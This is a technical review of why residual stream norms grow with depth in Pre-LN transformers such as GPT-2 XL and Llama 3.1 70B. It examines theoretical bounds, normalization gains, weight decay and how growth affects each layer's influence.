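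The 2023 researchers had a similar first idea for GPT-2 XL but dropped it because LayerNorm removes the stream's norm from the sublayers' inputs. Ji and colleagues write that normalization stops the variance from growing, which is true of each sublayer's input, but the stream of a Pre-LN network still grows as the sublayers add their outputs to it. Ji and colleagues use the result only to motivate normalization, not as a quantitative prediction for trained models.

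With normalization, there is a limit on how much any layer can write:

1. Before the gain, a normalized vector has norm √d, whatever the length of the stream.
2. The gain multiplies this norm by at most the largest gain in the layer.
3. Each matrix multiplies the norm of what it reads by at most a fixed number, its largest singular value.
4. Attention weights sum to one, so the average that a head takes is no longer than the longest vector in it. In the MLP, the GELU activation function never increases the absolute value of a coordinate.
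5. Offsets add vectors of fixed length.

If the weights, gains and offsets obey the same limits in every layer, it follows that some number B is an upper limit on the norm of every layer's write. By the triangle inequality, the norm after L layers is then at most

‖x₀‖ + L · B

where x₀ is the embedding. This is linear growth, and the stream reaches it only if every write is as large as possible and parallel to the stream.

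Steady exponential growth must eventually exceed this limit. The 2023 inequality implies that, at a constant growth rate, the combined norm of a layer's attention and MLP writes is at least a fixed fraction of the stream's norm. This minimum therefore rises 4.9-fold between layers 5 and 41. One type of sublayer could supply the whole increase, but the other's relative contribution would then shrink. In GPT-2 XL, both types of writes grow at about the same rate as the stream, although the attention writes fall behind after about layer 30.

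Layer outputs can grow with depth even if the weights don't. The early layers' outputs may be much smaller than the limit B, and later layers with weights of the same size could produce larger outputs if the stream turned towards directions that those weights amplify more strongly. Exponential growth could continue this way until the outputs reached B. In GPT-2 XL, though, the attention weights do increase with depth.

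The same network can also be described without norm growth. Blake and colleagues prove that every Pre-LN network has an equivalent in which each addition scales down both the old stream and the new sublayer output, keeping the ratio between them. The predictions stay the same because the stream's norm doesn't affect the output of the sublayers or the final normalization. For the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, dividing the stream at layer l by 1.045 to the power l leaves a roughly constant norm. Each layer of the rescaled network shrinks the old stream by 4.3%, so the sublayer outputs no longer need to grow with depth. The relative contribution of each sublayer output is the same in both versions, so it is a better description of the network's behavior than the absolute norm.

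### The exponential upper bound

In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of trained Pre-LN networks by treating training as a control problem. The layers are steps in time, and their outputs steer the residual stream towards a state with low loss.

Their first result is that, without weight decay, training puts no limit on the size of the writes. This is plausible because multiplying the embedding and every write by ten leaves a Pre-LN model's predictions unchanged, so the loss does not depend on their overall size. However, this rescaling also leaves every growth rate unchanged, so an unlimited size is compatible with any pattern of growth from layer to layer.

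The second result applies to training with weight decay. After D layers, the average absolute value of the stream's coordinates is at most

(1 + C)ᴰ · ‖X₀‖/√(nd)

where n is the number of tokens, ‖X₀‖ is the norm of all their embeddings joined into one long vector, and C is a constant that depends on the strength of the weight decay. How much growth this permits depends heavily on C. Over 48 layers, the factor (1 + C)ᴰ is about 8 if C is 0.045 and about 295,000 if C is 0.3. Kan and colleagues do not give a formula for C in terms of the weight decay.

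To keep the proof simple, they assume a network that has only attention blocks, with one head each, and uses RMSNorm. They state that the argument extends to the full model. They show that each layer multiplies the norm of the whole set of token vectors by at most

1 + √n · γ · ‖W‖/‖x‖

where γ is the layer's largest gain, ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix that turns normalized inputs into writes, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the shortest token vector. The last step replaces everything after the 1 with the constant C.

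That step takes for granted that the gains and weights stay below some limit and that no token vector gets too short. Weight decay sets no hard limit on the weights, and many implementations do not apply it to the gains at all. The step also throws away useful information. The stream's norm is in the denominator, so the permitted growth rate falls as the stream gets longer. With a single token, and with B standing for γ‖W‖, the norm after a layer is at most

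(1 + B/‖x‖) · ‖x‖ = ‖x‖ + B

If B has the same limit in every layer, this reduces to the linear bound. The exponential bound still holds, but it is much weaker.

For Peri-LN, which also normalizes each sublayer's output, Kan and colleagues derive a bound on the average absolute value that grows linearly with depth and a bound on the variance that grows quadratically. The reasoning is the same as for the limit B, except that the gain and offset of the output normalization limit how much each sublayer can add. Both bounds use the largest gain and offset in any layer, so they would be of little use if these rose steeply with depth.

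An upper bound can't show that growth occurs, because a stream whose norm never changed would also satisfy it. Proving that growth must be exponential would require a lower bound, which could come from showing that training keeps both the relative contribution and the cosine above some positive value in every layer. Kan and colleagues trained their own Pre-LN model of GPT-2 XL's size and report that its growth stayed below the exponential bound, but any model that meets the theorem's assumptions must stay below it, even if its norm grows only linearly. They cite other researchers' measurements as evidence that exponential growth happens.

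## Why trained layers write larger outputs at greater depth

In GPT-2 XL, the norms of the attention and MLP outputs grow with depth at roughly the same rate as the norm of the residual stream, although normalization gives every block an input of fixed norm. Researchers who measured this in 2023 considered two causes. Later layers could have larger weights, which would turn the same input into a larger output. Or some property of the stream could survive normalization, increase from layer to layer, and make the outputs larger.

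Their candidate for such a property was the number of features in the stream, where a feature is a direction that carries some piece of information. They illustrated it with two vectors of norm 1:

x = ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and y = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1)

In a toy MLP, one neuron responds to alternating signs and another to a difference between the first and third coordinates. The vector x gives these neurons inputs of 200 and 0, and y gives them 100 and 100. A sigmoid, which squashes large positive numbers to 1, then gives y the longer output. (The researchers wrote the two outputs as (1, 0) and (1, 1). A sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so the first should be (1, 0.5), but y still wins.)

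GPT-2 uses GELU instead, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. The outputs become (200, 0) and (100, 100), with norms of 200 and 141, so the vector with more features now produces the shorter output. The example shows that inputs of equal length can produce outputs of different lengths, but it gives no reason to expect that more features mean longer outputs in GPT-2.

### Tests on the attention weights

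An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it reads, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The length of the vector the head writes to the residual stream depends mostly on W_OV, the product of the value and output matrices. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 heads, and so 25 of these products.

The researchers measured each product by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm predicts the size of the output for a random input. If the coordinates of x are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Wx‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm of W. Comparing Frobenius norms across layers therefore amounts to giving every layer the same kind of random input and comparing the lengths of the outputs.

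The norms of W_OV grow approximately exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the attention output. The offset that the attention block adds to its output is negligible until the last few layers, where it rises sharply. This is good evidence that the outputs grow because the weights are larger.

However, the absolute sizes do not match. When the researchers added up the outputs of all 25 heads for a random input, the sum was about five times as long as the real attention output. Each head's Frobenius norm is about as large as the norm of the whole real output, and 25 unrelated vectors of equal length add up to one that is √25 = 5 times as long. This explains the factor of five, but not why the real output is so much smaller.

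The researchers suggested that heads may put much of their attention on the first token, whose contribution may be small, and that random vectors may be a poor model of the stream. Averaging over positions would also shorten the vector a head reads, since unrelated vectors partly cancel. These factors would affect the growth rate only if their influence changed with depth, which the researchers did not test.

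They also used weights into which TransformerLens had multiplied the normalization gains, so the growth of W_OV may come from the gains, the value matrices, the output matrices, or some combination of these.

### Tests on the MLP

An MLP has a nonlinear step between its two matrices, so no single matrix norm gives the length of its output. The researchers instead fed each layer's MLP random vectors normalized to mean 0 and variance 1. These inputs have the same distribution at every depth, so any growth in the outputs must come from the MLPs' parameters.

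From layer 30 to layer 43, the test outputs grew exponentially at the same rate as the real MLP outputs. Where the rates differ, the test can't rule out the parameters as the cause of the growth, because their effect may appear only with realistic inputs.

The matrix norms did not explain the growth of 4.5% per layer. The norms of the input matrix, of the product of the input and output matrices, and of the input offset multiplied by the output matrix all grew much more slowly than that. The output offset was small and did not grow with depth.

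What did rise at about the right rate was the share of active neurons, meaning those whose input to the GELU is positive. It grew exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, on random inputs as well as real ones, so at least part of the rise comes from the parameters too. A plot of matrix norms can easily miss this. Suppose a neuron has input weights w and offset b. For a random normalized input, the neuron's value before the GELU has mean b and standard deviation ‖w‖, so the chance that it is active is

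Φ(b/‖w‖)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A neuron with b = −‖w‖ is active 16% of the time, and one with b = −½‖w‖ is active 31% of the time. Offsets that become less negative with depth could therefore nearly double the share of active neurons while the input matrix stays the same size. The researchers did not report this ratio.

If the neurons write in unrelated directions, the output's norm grows with the square root of the number of active neurons, so 4.5% more active neurons make the output only 2.2% longer. Some of the remaining growth could come from the mild growth in the weights, from neurons that fire more strongly, or from neurons whose writes point in similar directions.

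The pieces of evidence also come from different parts of the network:

| Layers | MLP output on random inputs | Share of active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to about 20 | no match with real growth reported | grows exponentially |
| About 20 to 30 | no match with real growth reported | exponential growth has ended |
| 30 to 43 | grows at the real rate | exponential growth has ended |

The evidence that the parameters cause the growth is strongest in layers 30 to 43, but neither the matrix norms nor the share of active neurons explains the growth there. There is little evidence for any particular source between about layer 20 and layer 30.

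Random vectors also activate about four times as many neurons as real stream vectors, which explains why they produce much longer outputs. The MLP's output clearly depends on the stream's direction, but the researchers did not investigate what makes real vectors different. Their tests suggest that larger effective weights are the main cause in attention and the late MLPs, but do not rule out the second hypothesis for the earlier MLPs.

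### Output matrices grow and input matrices stay flat

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that in the GPT-2 family, the weight norms of the matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output and MLP output matrices) grow with depth. The norms of the query, key and MLP input matrices either stay roughly constant or start large, fall quickly and then level off.

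If later layers need larger outputs, we would expect their output matrices in particular to be larger, because a larger output matrix directly increases the norm of what a layer adds to the residual stream. Larger query and key matrices mainly change which positions a head attends to, and a larger MLP input matrix changes which neurons are active as well as how strongly.

The growth is much weaker in GPT-2 large and XL than in small and medium, and the two larger models also have smaller weights overall. This fits the much slower growth of the stream in XL than in small, and the mild trend that the 2023 researchers found in XL's MLP matrices. But it makes the steep growth of W_OV in XL harder to explain. The output matrix is only one factor of W_OV, so the value matrices or the gains probably contribute.

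### Normalization gains in 16 models

Larger gains could explain the larger outputs, since a larger gain scales up a block's entire input. Srivastava and Kanan examined the gains in 16 trained models from nine families. In most of these models, the gains in front of the MLP blocks get larger with depth and change direction gradually from layer to layer. The gains in front of the attention blocks show no clear trend in size or direction.

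Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B are exceptions, as their MLP gains show no clear trend either. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, is another exception because its MLP gains change steadily in direction but not in size.

In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow nearly the same rising curve, as if each layer's vector were a shared vector scaled by a single number. The other 1% or so deviate strongly. Some rise in front of the MLP but fall in front of attention, and others stay near zero throughout. Srivastava and Kanan attribute the vector's change in direction to these few coordinates.

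The reported total rotation of the gain vectors in Llama 2 7B, about 143 degrees, is an angle on a two-dimensional map. The map was made with multidimensional scaling, which keeps the distances between vectors as close as possible to the original distances. Two vectors with only positive coordinates can never be more than 90 degrees apart, and trained gains are mostly positive, so the real angle between the first and last gain vectors is almost certainly much smaller. Multidimensional scaling also tends to bend any smoothly changing sequence into an arc. The map shows that neighbouring layers have similar gains, but it's a poor measure of how far the gains rotate.

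A modest rise in the gains can produce a large rise in the output. In a Pre-LN model with 1.3 billion parameters that Srivastava and Kanan trained, the input gains roughly doubled from the first of its 24 layers to the last, a rise of about 3% per layer. The output of a Llama-style MLP can grow with the square of its input, so doubling the input gain can quadruple the output.

Doubling the gain in front of attention doubles the values that the heads copy, but it also quadruples the attention scores, because each score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both have doubled. The heads would then concentrate on fewer positions unless the query and key matrices shrank to compensate. This may be why the trend appears in front of the MLP and not in front of attention.

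The gains don't expand what a Pre-LN model can compute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that a matrix always follows the gain and can absorb it. The gains still help training. In Llama models with 0.12 billion parameters, removing them raised the final loss by about 0.028, or by 0.015 after the learning rate was retuned.

Their explanation for the benefit also suggests why gains might rise with depth. In a simple linear model, with gains that start at 1 and weights that start at 0, gradient descent in very small steps keeps

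γ² − ‖w‖² = 1

where γ is one gain and w is the column of weights that it multiplies. The gain and the weights therefore grow together. If the product γ‖w‖ has to reach 2, the gain ends at 1.60, and if the product has to reach 4, the gain ends at 2.13. A real transformer is far from this model. Still, if later layers need larger effective matrices for any reason at all, rising gains are what one would expect to see.

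### Overwriting instead of cancelling

The 2023 researchers' favoured explanation for the growth is that writing new information at a larger size is easier than deleting old information. To delete a vector v that is no longer useful, a layer would have to write −v, but it reads only a normalized stream, which doesn't indicate v's original length. Writing larger outputs instead would make v a smaller and smaller part of the total. The researchers described this as a guess and did not test it.

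In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measured how much the norm varies among stream vectors with similar directions. Normalization removes this variation from a layer's input. They trained five Pre-LN models with 18 to 40 layers, sorted the stream vectors at every layer into 32,000 groups by direction, and compared the norms within each group. On average, the 10th percentile was 0.72 to 0.81 times the group's mean norm, depending on the model, and the 90th percentile was 1.21 to 1.30 times the mean.

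If the residual streams of two tokens point in the same direction but have different norms, normalization gives the layer the same input for both, so the layer adds an output of the same size to each. That output changes the direction of the smaller stream more. Training can fit the size of a layer's output to the typical norm at its depth, but not to the norm of each token.

The next table applies the widest of these ranges, from the 18-layer model, to two cases. In the first, the layer adds an orthogonal write that is 30% as long as the average stream. In the second, it reads the size of v in the normalized stream and adds the write that would delete v if the stream had the average norm.

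| Stream norm relative to the average | How far the write turns the stream | What remains of v after the attempted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 22.5° | −38% |
| 1.00 | 16.7° | 0% |
| 1.30 | 13.0° | 23% |

The negative figure means the layer overshoots, leaving a smaller vector pointing the other way. For about 80% of tokens, the deletion leaves less than 40% of v. The real error may be smaller, because the vectors within a group differ slightly in direction, and a layer could use those differences to estimate the norm.

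Cancelling is therefore imprecise, but overwriting at GPT-2 XL's growth rate is very slow. Each layer reduces the relative size of old content by at most 4.3%. Overwriting would take about 21 layers to bring v down to 40% of its relative size, while a single attempt at cancelling does this for most tokens. Overwriting also weakens everything that earlier layers wrote, including what later layers still need. One of the researchers suggested that some circuits might amplify information that has to last, but nobody has identified such circuits as part of this mechanism.

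Even the 4.3% figure assumes that each layer's write is orthogonal to the stream. If the cosine between them is 0.1, norm growth of 4.5% per layer reduces the old direction's share by only 2.2% per layer, because part of each write reinforces what is already there. GPT-2 XL's writes lie partly along the stream, so its old content probably fades more slowly than its norm grows.

If unpredictable norms make cancelling hard, layers should cancel most readily where the norm is predictable. They do so at the first token, whose stream hardly depends on the prompt. However, the late declines in some Pythia models and the partial erasing in the first half of the Llama models suggest that layers can also remove content at ordinary tokens, which weakens the case that they must grow the stream instead. Layers don't receive the norm as input, which probably makes deletion less accurate, but the evidence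 does not show that training produces growth as a substitute for deletion.

### Writing more to keep an effect

A second explanation, which doesn't require deletion, is that as the residual stream's norm grows, an output of a given norm changes the stream's direction less. Csordás and colleagues point out that training can compensate by increasing the weights of later layers.

Larger outputs increase the norm of the residual stream, so later layers need still larger outputs to have the same relative effect. If every layer's output ends up with about the same size relative to the stream and about the same alignment with it, the norm grows exponentially with depth. The growth is then a by-product of layers having similar influence.

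GPT-2 XL fits this well, since its layers' outputs grow largely in proportion to the residual stream. The tests of the weights also fit, since they suggest that later layers have larger effective weights. Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE models scale each block's output by an explicit learned multiplier, which is 6 to 25 times as large in the last layer as in the first.

Llama 3.1 70B fits this explanation less well. Csordás and colleagues found that its sublayer outputs grow more slowly than its residual stream, most noticeably in attention, and that this trend reverses only in the last few layers. If later layers need a fixed relative contribution to be useful, most of this model's later layers fall short of it. Training may still push later layers to write larger outputs while something offsets that push, or those layers may have less to add.

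The argument also does not explain why late layers write more, rather than early layers writing less. Only relative sizes affect a Pre-LN network's predictions, so early writes of size 0.2 followed by late writes of size 1 have the same effect as early writes of size 1 followed by late writes of size 5, provided that everything else in the stream shrinks by the same factor. The argument therefore concerns the ratio between early and late writes and does not predict their absolute size at any depth.

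Nor does it predict the growth rate, because it doesn't say how much each layer needs to turn the stream.

### Writes that point along the stream

A write that points exactly along the residual stream lengthens it without changing its direction, so the next block reads the same normalized vector it would have read without the write. Figliolia and Millidge argue that such writes are wasteful because they increase the norm, which reduces the effect of every later write.

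The first version of another network design multiplied each layer's output by the current norm of the residual stream, so that every layer would have the same relative effect whatever the norm. Training was very unstable. Layer outputs often resemble layer inputs, especially early in training, so each layer partly amplified its input. This amplification compounded from layer to layer, and the norm grew exponentially.

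An ordinary Pre-LN network has no such multiplier. If its layers write vectors of constant length, the norm grows at most linearly, even when the writes are perfectly aligned. Alignment can therefore explain why writes of a given size produce so much growth, but not why later layers write larger vectors.

If this explanation is right, layer outputs should correlate positively with the residual stream, as they do in GPT-2 XL and in Kedia and colleagues' models. The first half of the Llama models does not fit this explanation, because layers there partially erase the stream even though its norm still grows.

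A positive cosine with the stream doesn't prove that a write is wasted, either. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular features of equal size, (1, 1), and a layer strengthens the first by 10%. The write (0.1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with the stream, yet it changes the balance between the features, and the next layer can read that change. It also lengthens the stream by 5.1%, slightly more than a typical layer of GPT-2 XL does. Only the part of a write that is parallel to the stream has no effect on the next block's input, and that part accounts for half of this write's squared length. Researchers would have to measure the parallel part at each layer to know how much of the growth has no use.

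### Gains as a code for depth

Srivastava and Kanan propose that the growth reflects a code for layer position. Transformers receive explicit information about each token's position in the text. In this account, training also creates a signal for each layer's position in the stack, encoded in the size and direction of the MLP gains.

The gains vary with depth in an orderly way in most of the 16 models, so an observer could often estimate a layer's position from its gains. The same is true of any quantity that rises steadily with depth, and it does not mean that the network uses the gains to encode position. An ordinary transformer has separate weights for every layer, so layer 20 can behave differently from other layers without a signal that identifies it. Its gains feed only into the matrices directly after them. In a looped model, which runs the same layers several times, such a signal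 could carry information that the weights don't.

One can multiply the normalization gains into the weight matrices that follow them. This removes the depth trend from the gains without changing what the network computes, so the trend in how strongly the blocks respond remains. The trend appeared in the gains because of how training happened to divide the scale between the gains and the matrices.

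The hypothesis also predicts that the pattern should appear wherever networks use depth in this way. The attention gains do not show it in any of the Pre-LN models, and the MLP gains do not show it in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or Gemma 7B. These exceptions are easier to explain if the gains are one of several ways a network can set the size of its outputs. In that case, rising gains are part of how the growth happens, along with larger output matrices and more active neurons, and the reason for the growth must be something else.

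### Weight decay

Weight decay should work against larger weights in later layers because it shrinks weights in proportion to their size. A matrix five times as large loses five times as much per step, so it needs a stronger or more consistent gradient to stay that size. Figliolia and Millidge give this as one reason why later layers' outputs grow more slowly than the stream. The 2023 researchers instead reasoned that if models trained with weight decay still develop weights that increase exponentially with depth, the increase must do something useful.

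The growth occurs even under weight decay. OPT was trained with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, and its norm grows almost exponentially over long stretches. Some GPT-Neo and Pythia models show the late decline in norm, although GPT-Neo's coefficient was 0.1 and Pythia's was 0.01, so the strength of weight decay does not obviously explain the decline.

Srivastava and Kanan trained their main series of models without weight decay, and in their Pre-LN models both the variance of the stream and the gains still rise with depth. The gains therefore cannot be rising only because decay penalizes the matrices and not the gains. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of decay on the growth rate, because the models also differ in size, data and architecture. Training the same model several times with different decay coefficients and comparing the norm curves would isolate it.

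Weight decay may have only a weak effect on the growth rate, because it acts on the absolute size of the weights, whereas the growth rate is a ratio. Training can shrink the embedding and all the layers' outputs by the same factor, which lowers the penalty without changing the predictions or the ratio between early and late layers. An exponential rise in the weights therefore need not bring an exponential penalty, which weakens the 2023 researchers' argument. McClendon and colleagues showed that removing decay lets activations keep growing during training, but this result concerns overall size and doesn't establish whether the ratio between layers changes.

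#### Gains and the exemption from decay

Many training programs exempt the normalization gains from weight decay. The 2023 researchers learned this after publishing and added a correction citing minGPT, a compact teaching version of GPT. Wang and colleagues note that the code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs in how it treats the gains.

The exemption makes it easier for training to lengthen outputs. To double the input to the hidden units of an MLP in GPT-2 XL, training can double either 1,600 gains or about 10 million weights in the input matrix. If only the matrix is subject to decay, the gains can grow without penalty while the matrix shrinks. Wang and colleagues prove that something like this happens in a simple linear model. The expected squared size of the gains grows without limit over training when decay applies only to the weights, but the gains stay bounded when it applies to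 both.

The 2023 researchers noted that if this tendency ran its full course, real models would have tiny matrices and huge gains. GPT-2 does not show this pattern. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, Conjecture found gains centred on about 0.45, less than half the usual starting value of 1. The tendency may be too slow to affect most gains much before training ends. It did affect the final normalization in Srivastava and Kanan's 1.3-billion-parameter models, where the gain, which had no weight decay, grew until rounding errors in the output scores destabilized training. However, a larger final gain can also lower the loss directly, by increasing the scores and making the model's predictions more confident.

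Decaying the gains appears to help a Pre-LN design. Wang and colleagues trained 0.5-billion-parameter Gemma models and got a lower loss when they decayed the gains that feed a matrix. Decaying the gains at the output of a block raised the loss, because no matrix follows to make up for a smaller gain.

#### What is unknown about GPT-2

The 2023 researchers could not establish whether OpenAI used weight decay for GPT-2, which matters because the most detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 XL. If OpenAI used no decay, large weights in later layers incurred no penalty, so their presence is weak evidence that they are useful. If decay applied to the matrices but not to the gains, growth in the gains still went unpenalized. Only if decay applied to both would growth have faced a penalty wherever it occurred, and even then shrinking all the writes together could have reduced that penalty.

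The published weights of GPT-2 XL store the gains separately from the matrices, so anyone can measure how much of the growth of W_OV comes from each. The 2023 tests could not separate the two because they used the merged weights. Gains of about 0.45 in GPT-2 medium would be consistent with weight decay on the gains during training, but the loss alone could also have made them that small.

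## What growth does to the influence of each layer

Growth of the residual stream can weaken a layer's influence in two ways, which papers often conflate. An earlier layer's output becomes a smaller part of the stream as the stream's norm grows. Later layers' outputs can also have less effect, but only if their norms don't grow in proportion to the stream's.

If a layer adds a vector of norm 30 perpendicular to a stream of norm 100, it turns the stream by about 17 degrees. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 1.045 per layer, the stream's norm reaches 488 after 36 more layers. If no later layer has strengthened or removed the original vector, its norm is now 6% of the stream's, down from 30%. A new perpendicular vector of norm 30 would turn the stream by only about 3.5 degrees. To turn it by 17 degrees, a layer would have to add a vector of norm 146.

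If writes keep pace with the stream, each new layer keeps its influence and only the old writes fade. The number of layers in which an unchanged write loses half its share is

ln 2 / ln g

where g is the growth rate. This gives about 16 layers at 1.045, and about 4 layers at GPT-2 small's average of 1.20. If writes lag behind the stream, the stream grows more slowly, so old writes fade more slowly too, but each new layer turns the stream less.

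The table compares two 48-layer networks. In both, the stream starts with norm 1 and every layer's write is perpendicular to the stream. "Share" means the norm of a layer's write divided by the norm of the final stream.

| Layer | Turn, if writes are 30% of the stream | Share of final stream | Turn, if every write has norm 1 | Share of final stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17° | 4% | 45° | 14% |
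| 24 | 17° | 10% | 12° | 14% |
| 48 | 17° | 29% | 8° | 14% |

In the network with constant writes, the last layer changes the stream's direction much less than the first, but both writes are equally large in the final stream, from which the model makes its prediction. So a late layer can have little effect on the layers after it and still have as much direct effect on the prediction as any other layer. Whether late layers "contribute less" depends on which of these two effects is measured.

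### Layers that read only recent writes

If the outputs of earlier layers fade, later layers should depend on them less. An experiment on GPT-2 XL tested this by giving each sublayer only the sum of the most recent outputs, up to a limit called the layer horizon, instead of the whole stream. With very short horizons, the model's loss was nearly 9, compared with 3.14 for the unmodified model. The loss fell smoothly as the horizon grew, most steeply between 10 and 25, and then approached its normal value. GPT-2 small seemed too small to show the effect.

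This is roughly what we would expect from growth of 4.5% per layer, if the horizon counts layers. The experiment's description counts sublayers in one place and layers in another, which changes the scale by a factor of two. With a horizon of 10 layers, the old stream being removed is 64% as long as the current one. If the recent writes are perpendicular to the old stream, removing it turns the current stream by 40 degrees. With a horizon of 25 layers, the old stream is 33% as long, and the turn is 19 degrees.

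But the experiment is seriously confounded because longer horizons also restrict fewer layers. A horizon of 20 removes nothing from layer 8, which has fewer than 20 layers before it. A horizon of 10 restricts about 38 of the 48 layers, and a horizon of 25 only about 23. The loss would therefore fall with longer horizons even if layers used old and recent writes equally. A fairer test would compare horizons of up to 20 layers while restricting only layer 20 and deeper. This would keep the set of restricted layers the same, but it would not measure how the first 20 layers use older writes.

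Attention sinks may cause a second problem. In GPT-2 XL, the first token's large norm probably comes from early writes that the middle layers leave in place. A late layer with a short horizon would read the first token without those writes, which could disrupt attention at every position. Some of the extra loss may come from this disruption rather than from missing information about the text. Leaving the first token's stream intact would separate the two causes.

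### Writes that lag in Llama 3.1 70B

The best direct evidence that writes lag behind the growth of the residual stream comes from Csordás and colleagues, who measured relative contributions in Llama 3.1 70B on ten random GSM8K problems. On average, a layer's relative contribution is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The first token's massive activation probably doesn't explain the drop, since writes at that token are tiny relative to its stream both before and after the middle.

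They also measured the cosine between each write and the stream. They interpret a cosine near zero as adding something new, a negative cosine as erasing something, and a positive cosine as strengthening something already there. The cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next layers, and then negative for the rest of the first half. It turns sharply positive again at the same depth where the relative contribution drops.

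Csordás and colleagues warn that this interpretation is rough. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a cosine doesn't correspond cleanly to adding or erasing one feature. A layer can also erase one feature and add another in the same write. If it deletes a component of size 1 and adds a new perpendicular one of size 3, the cosine is about a third as negative as it would be for the deletion alone.

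The smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models follow a similar pattern, but the later layers of the Qwen 3 models keep a steadier relative contribution, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the early layers contribute less than the late ones. All of these are Pre-LN models with growing streams, so growth does not automatically reduce the relative contribution of later layers. The paper lists its restriction to Llama and Qwen as a limitation and notes that other models may behave differently.

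### What skipping a late layer changes

A small write can still be important, so Csordás and colleagues also tested how each layer affects later ones. They ran a prompt normally, then again with one layer skipped, and measured how much the write of each later layer changed. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, because a layer might matter only rarely.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping an early layer changed what later layers added to the residual stream a great deal, while skipping a layer in the second half changed it little. Late layers were still about as important as early ones for the prediction at the current token, as measured by the change in the output probabilities. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers do important work, but mostly independently of each other.

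They then skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. This suggests that the late layers adjust the prediction at each position and produce little that other positions use.

The size of the writes explains some of this. Removing a write that turned the stream by 3.5 degrees barely changes what the next layers read, so their writes barely change. But the final stream still loses the removed write, and even a small write can affect the prediction if it points in a direction that separates two likely next words. The write can affect later tokens only through the attention blocks of later layers, and few of these remain late in the network.

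In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative contributions, the cosines and the effects on other tokens all change near the middle. Norm growth alone doesn't explain why they change there, because a smoothly growing norm should weaken constant writes gradually. Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the stream at each layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From around the middle onward, these early predictions move quickly towards the final one, and their five most likely tokens increasingly match the final five. This looks more like a learned change of task than a side effect of the growing norm.

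### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that growth itself makes deep layers ineffective. Their argument concerns the derivative of the stream after a sublayer with respect to the stream before it:

J = I + F · N′

The identity matrix I comes from adding the layer's write to the stream. F is the derivative of the write with respect to the normalized input. N′ is the derivative of normalization and is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the stream's standard deviation. If F stays the same size while σ grows, F · N′ shrinks towards zero and J approaches I, so a small change in the stream passes through the layer almost unchanged.

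To turn this into a theorem, they assume that the streams and weights at every layer are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The proof also gives the weights the same scale at every depth and treats attention as nearly uniform over tokens. The norm of the derivative across the whole network is then at most

∏ (1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²)

with one factor for each layer l, where A and B are the same for all layers. If the variance grows exponentially, the later factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a fixed number M, however deep the network is.

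Sun and colleagues infer from the bound M that deep layers are close to the identity. This conclusion has to come from the individual factors, which limit each layer's departure from the identity to about A/σ. The bound alone doesn't imply it, because a network whose layers each rotated the stream by 90 degrees would also have a derivative of norm 1, and none of its layers would be close to the identity.

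This result depends on A being constant, which may not hold for trained weights. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention output. F should then grow roughly as fast as σ, which would keep F · N′ about the same size at every depth.

More generally, the variance alone doesn't determine how close a layer is to the identity. Multiplying the embedding and every write by ten raises the variance a hundredfold but leaves J unchanged, because F grows tenfold and N′ shrinks tenfold. Closeness to the identity depends on the size of the layer's response relative to the stream, which can take any value even when the variance is large.

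#### Constant weights do not give exponential growth

The assumption of constant weights also conflicts with exponential growth. The proof sets the remaining constants to 1, so that the variance follows

σₗ₊₁² = σₗ² (1 + 1/σₗ) = σₗ² + σₗ

When the standard deviation σ is large, each layer adds about one half to it, so the variance grows quadratically with depth. Starting from 1, the variance reaches about 560 at layer 48. The paper's exponential expression is an upper bound that uses the first layer's σ in every factor, which would allow a variance of about 140 trillion at the same layer. The lemma describes the growth as sub-exponential.

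A weaker version of the argument holds even without exponential growth. With constant weights, a layer's departure from the identity still shrinks roughly in proportion to one over its depth, or more slowly if the writes are uncorrelated with the stream. Deep layers lose influence whenever their writes grow more slowly than the stream.

#### Evidence from trained models

Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and LLaMA2-13B, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Many layers beyond about the 18th could be removed individually with little loss of accuracy, while removing early layers did serious damage. To isolate the effect of normalization, they also trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in whether they used Pre-LN or Post-LN. Most layers after the first were nearly dispensable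 in the Pre-LN model, while the deep layers mattered more in the Post-LN model.

They also measured the angle between the streams at different layers, averaged over 256,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-7B, the angular distance falls below 0.2 after the 18th layer. A distance of 1 means 180 degrees, so 0.2 is 36 degrees. If a layer's write is perpendicular to the stream and 30% of its length, it turns the stream by 17 degrees, a distance of 0.09. A value under 0.2 therefore doesn't show that a layer is doing little. In the final third of LLaMA2-13B, the distance approaches zero, which is much stronger evidence that the layers there do little.

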